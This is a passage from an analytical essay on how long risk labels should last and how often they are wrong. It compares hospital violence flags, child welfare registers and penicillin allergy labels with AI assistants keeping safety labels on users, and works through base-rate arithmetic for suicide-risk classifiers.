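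The best-known evidence comes from a veterans' hospital in Portland, Oregon. *Managing Violent Patient Incidents* (Sparr, Drummond and Hamilton, 1988) describes how a committee there first tracked incidents and then set up electronic flags that alerted clinical and security staff to patients prone to violence. In 1989, Drummond and two colleagues reported that violent incidents in the high-risk group had fallen by 92%, and the veterans' health system kept the flags. Relias Media's *VHA tackles risks of HC violence* repeats the figure and quotes Drummond as saying that the hospital had "virtually eradicated violence" in this group.

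The fall in incidents was large, but the study covered one hospital and compared the same patients before and after the change, without a similar group who had no flag. The hospital chose these patients because they had recently been violent. Many people who are violent during one bad year would be calmer the next without any help, and this could account for a good part of the fall. Incidents could also fall if some flagged patients stopped coming to the hospital.

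The flags were also part of a wider programme. In Relias Media's *‘Flagging’ disruptive patients reduces violence*, Drummond describes a patient who kept phoning the hospital and seemed increasingly upset. Staff gave him a plan that let him call on Sundays and Thursdays. He liked the plan and called less often, but still felt connected to the hospital. If he became less likely to threaten anyone, that was probably due more to the plan than to the flag in his record.

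More recent evidence suggests a smaller benefit. In one emergency care study of 77,424 patients, staff posted signs as reminders about patients whom a risk assessment had identified as likely to be violent. After the signs went up, the share of patients involved in a violent event fell by about a quarter, from 0.93% to 0.68%. Other changes during the same period may have contributed, but the result is more believable than a 92% fall and suggests that telling staff to be careful can help. However, Edwell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the research), which concluded that most such measures, including flags, do not reliably reduce violence.

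The staff who use flags have mixed opinions of them. In *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags*, many nurses found them helpful reminders to approach a patient cautiously, but flags seemed unlikely to stop violence altogether. Rehabilitation staff in Ontario were more sceptical, and *Rehabilitation professionals’ perspectives and experiences with the use of technologies* sums up their view as "Technology won't prevent violence".

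Caution can also hurt the patient. Foltz and colleagues cite research in which patients with a flag for past violence had higher odds of being physically restrained. The flag may have made staff quicker to use restraints, or it may have correctly identified the patients most likely to become violent again.

### What carries over to an assistant

The experiment with Mr R applies most directly to AI companies. A safety summary resembles a chart note because its reader relies on someone else's description of an event. OpenAI scores its summaries for factuality and safety relevance, but such scores could easily miss a difference like the one between the two notes about Mr R, which were medically identical. "Ruth said her back hurts" and "Ruth claims her back hurts, and wants painkillers again" could both pass a check of the facts. A company could test whether the wording affects a model's answers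 by giving the same model both versions and comparing the results.

Companies could also repeat hospitals' mistakes in storing flags. If a system kept Ruth's label after a later assessment found her to be safe, it would have the same problem that Foltz and colleagues describe. Shared accounts could cause a problem like the one with the babies in San Francisco. If Ruth's teenage son used her account for his homework, a label based on either person's messages could affect the answers the other received.

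The main benefit of hospital flags is protecting staff from assault, which doesn't apply to chatbots because users can't physically attack them. An AI company has to justify a label by the harm it prevents to the user or to other people, and neither the Portland figures nor the warning signs provide evidence that labels prevent such harm.

A nurse who reads an old flag can also look at the patient. If he is sitting quietly with a broken wrist, she can dismiss the warning within seconds. An assistant has only what Ruth types, which may be a single sentence about painkillers. An old label is therefore likely to influence the assistant more than the nurse, unless the assistant asks Ruth a question first.

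Portland's care plans suggest that a label could be more useful if it recorded what helps as well as what to be careful about. A note about Ruth could say that in March she found it easier to talk when the assistant asked her directly about suicide. The man with the phone plan knew about the arrangement, and Drummond says some flagged patients enjoyed the attention so much that they would have worn a T-shirt announcing it. That doesn't fit the labelling theorists' prediction that labelled people become secretive, though it is an impression from someone who worked on the programme.

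A hospital can't treat the same patient twice, with and without a flag, the way a company can rerun a model, so it has to randomise across many patients or clinics. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, the protocol for one such randomised trial, describes an alert shown to primary care clinicians when a patient is at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. The alert appears at later visits only if the patient still meets the criteria. Under a similar rule, Ruth's label would be removed once she no longer met its criteria. The choice of criteria would matter a great deal, because if one were a mention of suicide in the past year, she would still have the label in September.

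## What happens to families labelled in child welfare records?

In the United States, a phone call about a child can leave a parent with a record that employers can see for decades. Unlike a hospital flag, which mostly affects care at the hospital that created it, a child welfare record can keep a parent from getting or holding a job across the state. It can also influence how investigators treat the next call about the family. Courts and lawmakers have argued for more than thirty years over how much proof such a record should require and how long it should last.

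### From a phone call to a register

States differ in the details, but New York's system has the usual steps. Anyone can call a state hotline to report suspected abuse or maltreatment, which includes neglect. Doctors, school officials and police officers must call if they suspect it. Hotline staff pass most reports to a local child protection agency. Its caseworkers investigate and mark the report "indicated" if they find enough evidence, or "unfounded" if they don't. Many states use "substantiated" instead of "indicated".

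A caseworker needs only a supervisor's approval, not a court's, to mark a report as "indicated". An indicated report puts the parent on the Statewide Central Register even if the agency never files a case in family court. According to the ACLU's *Poe et al. v. Harris-Madden et al* (2026), a class action complaint by three parents, fewer than 7% of New York City's investigations in 2022 led the agency to file one.

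Employers and licensing agencies in fields such as child care must check applicants against the register. An employer can hire someone with an indicated report, but New York State Senate's *Access to information contained in the statewide central register* (2022) requires the employer to explain in writing why that person was suitable. An employer choosing between two similar candidates therefore has a reason to pick the one without an indicated report.

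The register also affects later investigations. Under the law reproduced in Justia's *Statewide Central Register of Child Abuse and Maltreatment* (2022), hotline staff must immediately tell local investigators about earlier reports on the family, including reports from other counties. Investigators can also read unfounded reports, which the state seals from employers but keeps for ten years. They can't make a new finding solely because of an old unfounded report, but having read one might change how they interpret new evidence, such as an empty fridge. A parent who wants an unfounded report erased early must give "clear and convincing evidence" that the allegation was false, and a lack of evidence against the parent doesn't meet that standard.

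### A slap and nearly 17 years on the register

On 30 November 1989, Anna Valmonte hit her daughter Jasmine, who was about 11, in the face. She maintained that the blow did no harm and required no medical treatment. According to *Valmonte v. Perales* (1992), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the county marked the report "indicated" in February 1990 for excessive corporal punishment and inadequate guardianship. The family court put its own case on hold on condition that the family had counselling, intending to dismiss it later. Valmonte's name was due to stay on the register until October 2006.

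At the time, investigators needed only "some credible evidence" to make a finding against a parent. One believable witness could be enough, even if two equally believable witnesses supported the parent. If she appealed, the agency had to meet only the same low standard. She could require the agency to prove that the allegation was more likely true than false only after an employer had turned her down because of the report. If she won at that stage, the state hid the report from employers but did not delete it.

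In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled in *Valmonte v. Bane* that this procedure carried an unacceptably high risk of error. Its main evidence was that nearly 75% of people who asked the state to remove their names succeeded. In *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles*, Judge Jay Bybee (2009) relied on the same figure and explained that the earlier court had blamed the low standard of proof.

The 75% covers only contested findings, not the whole register. Parents with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all listings that were wrong could have been much lower. But some wrongly listed parents never appeal, perhaps because they can't afford a lawyer or don't know they are on the register. Still, contested findings usually failed when somebody checked them again, which is a bad result for a record that can keep people out of work.

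### New York's reform

New York raised the standard for investigators almost 28 years after the ruling. The change passed with the state budget in April 2020 and took effect in January 2022, as its sponsor announced (Montgomery (2020), in *Senator Montgomery's State Central Registry Reforms Included in Budget*).

| | Old rule | Rule from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof needed for a finding | "Some credible evidence" | "A fair preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not |
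| How long employers can learn of a maltreatment finding | Until 10 years after the youngest child in the report turns 18 | 8 years from the finding |
| How long employers can learn of an abuse finding | Until 10 years after the youngest child turns 18 | Unchanged |
| How long the register keeps an indicated report | Until 10 years after the youngest child turns 18 | Unchanged |

The higher standard applies to investigations that began on or after 1 January 2022. Under the old rule, an investigator with some believable evidence could make a finding even if they thought the allegation was only 30% likely to be true. The new rule doesn't allow that, but it still allows a finding at 51%, so a finding that barely meets the standard is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

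The old time limit depended on the child's age. A finding about a newborn stayed on the parent's record for 28 years, and one about a 17-year-old for about 11. The New York City Bar Association objected in *Support for Amendments to the Administration of the Statewide Register* that one instance of neglect created the same barrier to work as the worst physical or sexual abuse. The eight-year limit fixes this problem for maltreatment. If Valmonte's finding had counted as maltreatment under today's rule, employers would have stopped hearing about it in February 1998, more than eight years sooner than under the old one.

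The reform changed when the label expires for employers, but not how long the register keeps the report. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Review and Expunction of Central Registries and Reporting Records* (2024) confirms that the register still keeps an indicated report until ten years after the youngest child's 18th birthday. Investigators can therefore still read a neglect finding about a baby after twenty years, although it stops affecting most job applications after eight.

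Under another change, if a family court dismisses a case, the state must treat the same allegation as unproven when the parent appeals against the register entry. The state agency said it would not apply this rule to appeals completed before 2022, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Matter of Woodley v Poole*. People who had lost under the old rules could therefore remain listed for an allegation that a court had dismissed.

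The available figures don't show whether the reform has reduced mistakes. The ACLU complaint cites state data from 2020 to mid-2025, in which roughly 70% of parents who challenged a report got it changed or sealed. In 2021, the last year before the reform, parents won at least partly in 688 of 932 hearings, or 74%. The difference between these rates doesn't establish progress because the longer period includes 2021 and many later appeals concerned findings made under the old standard. Comparing appeals against findings made before and after the change would be more useful.

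A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the finding was false, because the state also seals reports that it considers true but irrelevant to working with children. In NYCLU's *Parents Sue New York Over Unconstitutional Delays*, one lawyer for parents describes the agencies as "getting it wrong 70% of the time", which is too strong for this reason and because the figure covers only people who appealed.

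The evidence on delays is clearer. The state has 90 days to carry out its first review of an appeal, but it took more than a year in over 8,000 of about 29,500 cases (27%). Parents who lose that review can go on to a hearing and face a second wait. Of about 20,400 people who had a hearing, over 4,800 waited at least a year for the decision.

One of the three plaintiffs, who uses the pseudonym Patrick Poe, says he learned of his listing in July 2025, when an employer who had offered him a job checked the register. The city had marked the report as indicated in December 2023, after an anonymous caller alleged that he had fought with his ex-wife over their son's scooter. He says investigators never spoke to him and he never received a notice. The state scheduled his hearing for April 2026, and he could not start the job in the meantime. His allegations are one side of a lawsuit that was still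 going on in March 2026. If they are accurate, a higher standard of proof did little to protect him, because nobody had asked for his evidence.

### Cleared by two courts and still listed

California's register, the Child Abuse Central Index, had no time limit for its most serious category. In March 2001, Craig Humphries's 15-year-old daughter took the family car, drove to her mother's home in Utah and said that Craig and his wife Wendy had been abusing her for months. Los Angeles deputies arrested the couple in April and took their two other children from school. The next day a detective, Michael Wilson, filed the case as a "substantiated" report, which put both parents on the register.

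Prosecutors dropped the charges over the summer. A doctor who had removed a melanoma from the girl's shoulder had examined her whole body several times during the months in question and had seen no sign of abuse. A criminal court declared the couple "factually innocent", and a juvenile court dismissed the allegations about their other children as "not true".

Neither ruling changed the register. The couple had learned from the notice of their listing that they should write to Detective Wilson if they disagreed, but he had left the unit by the time their lawyer got in touch. A sergeant refused to change the entry because, he said, the filing of charges suggested "some sort of crime did occur". When the state asked the sheriff's department to verify the report in 2003, a clerical worker confirmed that it was still substantiated. California deleted inconclusive reports after ten years if no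 new report arrived, but it had no procedure for removing a substantiated report unless the agency that filed it decided it was unfounded.

Bybee, writing for a federal appeals court, held that this violated the couple's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The listing damaged their reputation, which would not have been enough by itself, but it also burdened them in practice. Agencies had to check the index and investigate further before giving a listed person certain licences or custody of a relative's child. The court required California to notify people promptly and give them "some kind of hearing" in front of someone other than the original investigator.

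Bybee considered it "quite likely" that the state would list people by mistake, though nobody had measured the error rate. California had about 810,000 suspects on the index in 2004. That year, a state task force reported that about half the listings from one San Diego County agency should be removed because the agency no longer had the documents behind them. A missing file doesn't prove that a parent was innocent, and Bybee did not treat the 50% as an error rate. But nobody could check those listings any more. Nor could anyone check Anthropic's classification scores once the company had deleted the conversations behind them.

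The couple were still on the index in February 2010, even though they had won in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents cleared of false allegations remain on state’s child abuser list*. The Los Angeles Times' *High court shields county in child abuse listing case* (2010) reports that later that year, nine years into the couple's fight, the Supreme Court shielded the county from liability, at least temporarily.

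California now has an appeal procedure. The California Department of Social Services' *Child Abuse Central Index (CACI) Grievance Procedures* requires the county to send a notice and a hearing request form within five business days of submitting someone's name. The person then has 30 days to reply. This procedure would have given the Humphries family a way to appeal, but the short deadline is hard to meet for anyone who has moved.

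New York's hearings mainly test whether the original finding was correct and relevant, while Nebraska also considers what has happened since. Nebraska DHHS's *Central Registry Expungement FAQs* encourages people to send proof of completed therapy or parenting classes, or letters from their therapists. This could help a parent whose listing was accurate at first but no longer describes them. Ruth is in the same situation if she has recovered since March.

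### Does a finding predict later harm?

*Time to Leave Substantiation Behind* (Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake, 2009) examined a national sample of children and families whom agencies had investigated. The future risk to children was similar whether or not investigators had substantiated the report, which suggests that a substantiated finding does not pick out the most dangerous families.

This is not surprising, because an unsubstantiated report does not mean that nothing happened. Brett Drake, one of the researchers, had proposed a model in which a finding depends on both the harm and the strength of the evidence. An agency may make no finding when a toddler has a serious injury but there was no witness and both parents tell the same story, yet make one when a teacher sees a father slap his son. According to slides from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (2010), this means that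 families with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports may not differ much, and that agencies should offer help based on need instead of the official finding.

Later work reached similar results. *Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk* cites research at four American sites in which families with and without a substantiated report were indistinguishable on several measures of development or behaviour. Its own data showed no substantial difference between mothers with a child welfare finding and other mothers in the same communities, after adjusting for social and demographic differences. The study suggests that agencies may watch some poor communities more closely, and that the mothers with findings may simply be a selection of parents from those communities.

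There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. Agencies may give more help to families with a substantiated report, and if that help lowers their later risk, it would hide a difference that was there at the start. Researchers also often measure risk by counting new reports, and a family that a social worker visits every week has more chances to be reported than one nobody visits.

*Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* tests this second problem by looking at who makes the reports. If extra surveillance were the main cause of new reports, professionals would make a much larger share of later reports than of first ones. Its subtitle, "A Tempest in a Teapot", suggests that the paper treats the worry as exaggerated.

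Reports may still be useful as warnings, since both groups could be at much higher risk than families whom nobody has ever reported. But the official finding seems to add little to the fact that someone made a report, which is a problem for registers that use findings to decide who can work with children. AI companies would likewise need to test on their own users whether a flag that a reviewer confirmed predicts danger much better than one that a reviewer dismissed, rather than assume that it does.

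### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. When a call comes in, the software searches the county's databases for the people involved. These databases cover earlier child welfare cases, time in jail and the use of public services such as mental health care. A statistical model converts the records into a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. The staff member sees the score and also knows what the caller has alleged.

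The model predicts what the county will do, not whether a parent will hurt a child. If caseworkers have been too quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, a model trained on their decisions will give those families high scores. It also has more data on people who rely on public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) raises the concern that the tool could disadvantage families for seeking government help. A mother treated for depression at a public clinic leaves a record that the model can use, while a richer mother with a private therapist may not.

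The county took more care than many users of such software. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that two researchers analysed the software's ethics before the launch and that an independent evaluation followed. The evaluation, by Stanford researchers, found that staff became moderately better at identifying children who needed further help.

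A software fault later caused the tool to display some wrong scores for a time, and staff did not know which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that they were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could do this because they had other information, including the call itself. The study also found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily for one racial group in a way that would worsen past injustice.

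Staff also seem to have reduced the tool's racial gap. A 2022 paper found that relying on the tool alone would have led to more disproportionate investigation of Black children than staff decisions made with the tool. The county then told the researchers that its own analysts used a different dataset and counted cases differently. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the work with the county's data and reached the same main conclusion.

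*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with another child protection tool, found that giving staff access to the algorithm narrowed the racial gap in investigations of children with low risk scores. The estimates are imprecise, but taken at face value they suggest that the gap may have disappeared. This is compatible with the Allegheny study, which found that staff who had the tool did better than the tool alone, because the experiment instead compared staff with and without the tool. Together the two studies suggest that a score does least harm when the person reading it has independent information and the authority to disagree.

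### The case for keeping records

Suppose a doctor in one county reports a child's broken arm, and a year later a teacher in another reports bruises. The parents explain each injury, and neither investigator finds enough evidence to confirm abuse. If both agencies delete their files, a third investigator will treat the next injury as the first. A child can be hurt repeatedly without any single report looking serious enough to act on.

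Bybee accepted this argument while ruling against California. He wrote that reports which "only hint at abuse" can reveal a pattern when investigators combine them with other information, and that the state has a significant interest in keeping them. The opinion gives no figures on how many children the index had protected. But the finding by Kohl and colleagues supports him, because if unsubstantiated reports indicate a similar risk to substantiated ones, deleting them loses useful warnings.

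He objected to what California did with the list. He wrote that police could keep files of hunches and weak reports for their own investigations, but once agencies had to consult the index before granting a licence, a listing became "in substance, a judgment". Mistaken entries also make a register less useful for its original purpose. If California had listed every adult in the state, investigators could not have used the index to decide whom to worry about.

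New York similarly hides old neglect findings from employers but lets investigators read them. An AI company could restrict the note about Ruth in the same way, showing it only to a trained reviewer and only if she sent another alarming message. The model would then answer her September question about painkillers without knowing what happened in March. But it would also lack the note when answering her on 4 March, when she might be in danger and no reviewer would have time to step in.

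## How often are risk labels wrong, and why do the errors last?

Parents in New York win most of their appeals against the state register, but that result covers only the findings somebody checked. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published even a partial error rate for its risk labels. Any estimate of how many labels are right therefore has to start from the number of users at risk and an assumption about how good the classifier is.

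OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in both groups. These October 2025 estimates still appear to be the company's latest. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million. At the same rates, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

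OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot. The estimates are also based on what people write, which doesn't always show whether they are in danger. The 0.15% leaves out a man who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only about his tax return, and it may include a novelist whose draft the system misunderstood.

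### A worked example

Suppose a service has a million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide this week. Its classifier correctly flags 80% of those people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Both classifier rates are illustrative assumptions, because no company has published the real ones.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,200 | 4,990 | 6,190 |
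| Not labelled | 300 | 993,510 | 993,810 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 99.5% of safe users, but only 1,200 of the 6,190 people it labels are at risk. This share, its positive predictive value, is 19%. With the same error rates and the lower prevalence of psychosis or mania, it would be 10%.

Catching more of the people in danger hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 1,500, the share would rise to 23%. Reducing wrongful flags from 0.5% to 0.1% would raise it to 55%, though using a higher threshold to do this would also lower the 80% detection rate.

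OpenAI seems to prefer the lower threshold. It wrote in 2025 that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe* explains that the company tunes its moderation to avoid missing harmful content. That page covers text the model writes in a developer tool, so it is only indirect evidence about labels on users.

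The right threshold for flagging a user depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic uses a classifier in Claude that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide. Claude's users then see a banner with helpline details, which delays a novelist by a second or two. If a company stored the same flag as a label, she could get worse answers for months. A threshold that suits a banner is therefore probably too low for a label.

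Human review can remove many of the mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers checks each case before an alert goes out, and aims to do so in under an hour. If such reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags in the example and mistakenly confirmed 10% of the false ones, 68% of the remaining labels would be true. But across 900 million users, the example classifier would send them about 5.6 million cases a week. Human review is practical for a few alerts, but much less so for labels that any user might get. OpenAI hasn't described a similar check on each safety summary.

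OpenAI accepts that, even with reviewers, an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. The share of people in danger whom its systems catch is also uncertain. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists as unknown how often OpenAI fails to send parents an alert when it should.

### How errors build up

Those figures cover one week. If labels never expire, each week's mistakes add to the earlier ones. A much better classifier might wrongly label only 0.1% of safe users a week. If its mistakes are independent from week to week, a safe user's chance of going a year without a false label is 0.999^52, or 94.9%. About 5% of safe users would have a false label by the end of the year. At the earlier rate of 0.5% a week, about 23% would have one.

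In the service with a million users, about 5% of users, or 50,600 people, are labelled. Only 1,500 users are at risk in any one week, so even if all of them were labelled, they would make up about 3% of the labelled group.

It is unrealistic to assume the errors are independent, though, because a classifier that misjudges a crime writer this week will probably misjudge her next week too. If it made the same mistakes about the same people every week, the share of safe users with a false label would stay at 0.1% all year. The real figure should be between 0.1% and 5%, depending on how much the mistakes repeat. Fewer people would have a false label than if the errors were independent, but those who did would be harder to help, because the classifier would replace each label that expired.

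### False, outdated and misread labels

The errors counted so far are only labels that were false when the system wrote them. Many of the 1,200 correct labels in the table would eventually become outdated, as Ruth's would if she was suicidal in March and recovered in April.

A label can also be true but misread, as when a note accurately records what Ruth typed on 3 March but omits that she was quoting a song. OpenAI seems to expect similar confusion in its alerts to parents. *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, the Indonesian version of its page on parental controls, says the alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

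Different kinds of error need different remedies. A better classifier would produce fewer false labels, but only expiry or a fresh check can remove outdated ones. To prevent misreading, the system has to store enough of the context. Checking a summary's facts when the system writes it, as OpenAI did, would not catch a label that later goes out of date.

### Why nobody notices

Systems copy information, and correcting one copy doesn't correct the others. If OpenAI deleted Ruth's safety summary, her ordinary memory might still contain a sentence about suicidal thoughts, and a model could use that sentence when it next summarised her history. A reader who finds the same claim in three places may not realise that all three came from one message.

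A label also affects how later systems interpret new events, which is what OpenAI designed its safety summaries to do. This is reasonable up to a point. With the classifier in the table, Ruth's label on 3 March means a 19% chance that she is at risk. Suppose people at risk ask about maximum painkiller doses twice as often as others. When she asks on 4 March, the estimate should rise to about 32%.

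Now suppose that the system records Ruth's question about a bad back as a second self-harm flag, and that a later system treats the two flags as independent. The classifier flags 80% of people at risk and 0.5% of safe users, so the later system would multiply the odds that she is at risk by 160 for each flag. It would put the chance at about 97%, even though the first flag was probably a mistake and the second exists only because of the first.

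Caution can also hide the evidence that a label is wrong. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where "label" means a recorded outcome, not a note about a person. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him, so a judge who is too strict never finds out which jailed defendants would have come back. Child abuse hotlines have the same gap, because an agency learns the outcome only when staff decide to act on a call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this and found that models trained on outcomes became less accurate when outcomes were missing for the calls staff didn't act on.

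Suppose the assistant withholds the dose from Ruth and she is fine a week later. The caution may have protected her, or she may only have had a bad back, and the company can't tell which. If the assistant had answered normally and she had been fine, that would have been some evidence that the label was wrong. But an AI company is in a worse position than a judge, because it seldom learns what happened to a user even after a normal answer.

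Statistical methods can sometimes fill in missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these methods commonly assume everyone had some chance of having a known outcome. That assumption fails if every user with a suicide label gets the cautious answer, because there is no similar user who got a different one. The problem is harder still when the person deciding knew something missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do, unless it makes further assumptions.

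Appeals fill in a few of the missing outcomes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts if all the bans that users didn't appeal were correct, and about 1.2 million if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones. These are bans for any violation of its policies, so neither number measures how often risk labels are wrong.

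A more direct remedy comes from a problem that computer scientists call "apple tasting". Someone who throws away every apple that looks bad never finds out which were good. The method in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) is to taste a random few of the rejected apples. Doctors do something similar, with much more care, for patients whose records list a penicillin allergy.

### Penicillin allergy

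About one in ten people in Europe and the United States report a penicillin allergy, according to *Implementing PEN‐FAST for penicillin allergy delabeling in a high‐prevalence population*. *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing* cites estimates for hospital patients of 10% in Australia, 5% in Denmark and 3.2% in South Africa. Nearly all of these labels are wrong. *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of labelled patients who are truly allergic below 5%, which makes the label much less reliable than the imaginary classifier, at 19%.

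Many penicillin allergy labels were false when a doctor wrote them. *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score* describes how viruses often give children a rash, which doctors mistake for an allergy to the drug. Other labels record a real reaction that is misread as an allergy, such as nausea alone after a tablet. Nürnberg, Hörth and colleagues (2026) report in *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* that 24 of 179 patients with the label described reactions that did not involve the immune system.

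Some labels may be out of date. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* tested people who had once had a serious reaction, and concluded that giving them a dose of amoxicillin by mouth appears reasonably safe ten years after the reaction. That doesn't show whether their allergies had faded or had never existed.

These mistakes can last a lifetime because a patient with the label avoids penicillin and never learns that she can take it. She gets other antibiotics instead. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling* (Nürnberg, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) associates these drugs with more side effects, longer hospital stays and more resistant infections.

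The standard way to remove a penicillin allergy label is for a specialist to test the patient's skin with penicillin and, if there is no reaction, give a dose by mouth. The PALACE trial (Copaescu et al., 2023) tested whether low-risk patients could skip the skin test. Researchers at six centres in the United States, Canada and Australia selected low-risk adults using PEN-FAST, a score based on three facts about the patient's history, and randomly assigned them to the skin test followed by a dose, or to the dose alone.

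Of the 377 patients in the analysis, one in each group had an allergic reaction within an hour. Over the next five days, nine more immune reactions occurred in the group that skipped the skin test and ten in the other. None was serious. Most patients had one of the two lowest scores, so the trial doesn't show that everyone with the label can safely take a tablet. *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* cites research in which about 16 of 26,595 patients (0.06%) reacted severely to a test dose. It reports that such tests remove 96% to 99% of low-risk labels.

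Hospitals remove a smaller share of labels in everyday practice. Across the 42 studies in the 2025 review by Nürnberg and colleagues, staff removed the allergy label from 5,017 of 6,269 patients (80%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 32% to 99%. Not all of the other 20% were allergic, because the total includes patients who never completed a test.

### When a removed label comes back

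A wrong label can return after it has been removed. *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti and colleagues, 2022) reports on 81 patients followed for 8 to 16 months after a specialist nurse removed their penicillin allergy label. The label came back for 19 of them (23%), after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had reacted to penicillin again. In 18 cases, whoever restored the label didn't mention that an earlier assessment had found no allergy. Staff then repeated each restored label in a median of 17 notes.

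Nurses and medical assistants restored most of the labels. They probably asked a routine question about allergies, and patients gave the answer they had given for years. Patients were more likely to get the label back if the nurse had removed it after an interview, without a test, perhaps because they had less reason to believe the correction.

Most patients in the PALACE trial believed they were not allergic to penicillin after their labels were removed. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, reached 351 of them by phone six months later. Of these, 23 (6.6%) again called themselves allergic and 34 (9.7%) were still avoiding penicillin. Eighteen of the 23 had some reason to call themselves allergic, because they had reported a side effect during or after the trial. The researchers asked patients and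 didn't check their records, so the 6.6% is not directly comparable with the 23%.

*Rising to the Challenge* reports that staff at a veterans' hospital removed 53 labels and tracked the corrections, and only one label came back inappropriately. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a return rate of 23% is avoidable.

Corrections also get lost between organisations. In the German study, 13 family doctors answered questions about patients whose label the hospital had removed. Only three said that the discharge letter mentioned the removal, although the hospital's own files recorded it in all but one of the other cases. Ten of the 13 doctors had no penicillin allergy on record, but nine of those ten had never known about the allergy.

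If a wrong label is deleted, no record remains that it was wrong, so the next person may add it again. A dated entry such as "tested in 2021, not allergic" at least gives a nurse a reason to question a patient who reports the allergy. Similarly, if a reviewer found that Ruth had been quoting a song and deleted her label without recording why, the classifier could flag her the next time she quoted one.

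### What would count as a test for a user?

An assistant can't test a suicide label the way a doctor can test a penicillin allergy label, by giving the patient one dose, watching her, and treating her if she reacts. The assistant would have to give Ruth dangerous information to see whether she uses it.

Some labels can be checked without a test of that kind. A reviewer can reread the 3 March conversation and notice the song, much as pharmacists at the German hospital cleared 34 of 62 low-risk patients from their history alone. Rereading a random sample would also give the error rate that companies haven't published. If 19% of labels were true, a sample of 400 would usually estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

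The company would need to have kept the 400 private conversations for the reviewers to read, and the reviewers might disagree about them. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging the user's state of mind from the same text is probably no easier.

The assistant can't tell how Ruth is in September by rereading what she said in March. It could ask her, and for most people that would probably be enough. But someone planning an overdose can say that she is fine, and the assistant can't check her answer the way a doctor can look for a rash that a patient denies having.

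The closest equivalent to a test dose would be to ignore old labels for a random group of users, but only on low-stakes questions, such as one about a dose printed on the packet. The company could then compare how often those users and the others showed signs of a new crisis. The trial would have to be large. If no one in a group comes to serious harm, the highest plausible rate of harm is, by a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of people. For the 377 patients in PALACE, that is just under 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 users and a reliable way to learn whether any had been harmed.

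ChatGPT has more than enough users for the trial, but OpenAI would rarely learn about the harm. The trial would also be an experiment on people who may recently have been suicidal, so OpenAI should ask for their consent, which would require telling them about the label.

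## How long should a risk label last?

Even if a company can't test whether Ruth's label is still true, it can decide when the label should stop affecting the answers she gets. To set that date, it has to estimate how quickly the danger fades after a crisis, then weigh the harm that caution prevents against the trouble it causes people who are safe.

### A rule for expiry

Let p be the chance that a relevant request, such as Ruth's question about painkillers, is dangerous. Let B be the harm that a cautious answer averts if the request is dangerous, and C the cost of that caution to someone who is safe. The label earns its place while

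p × B > (1 − p) × C

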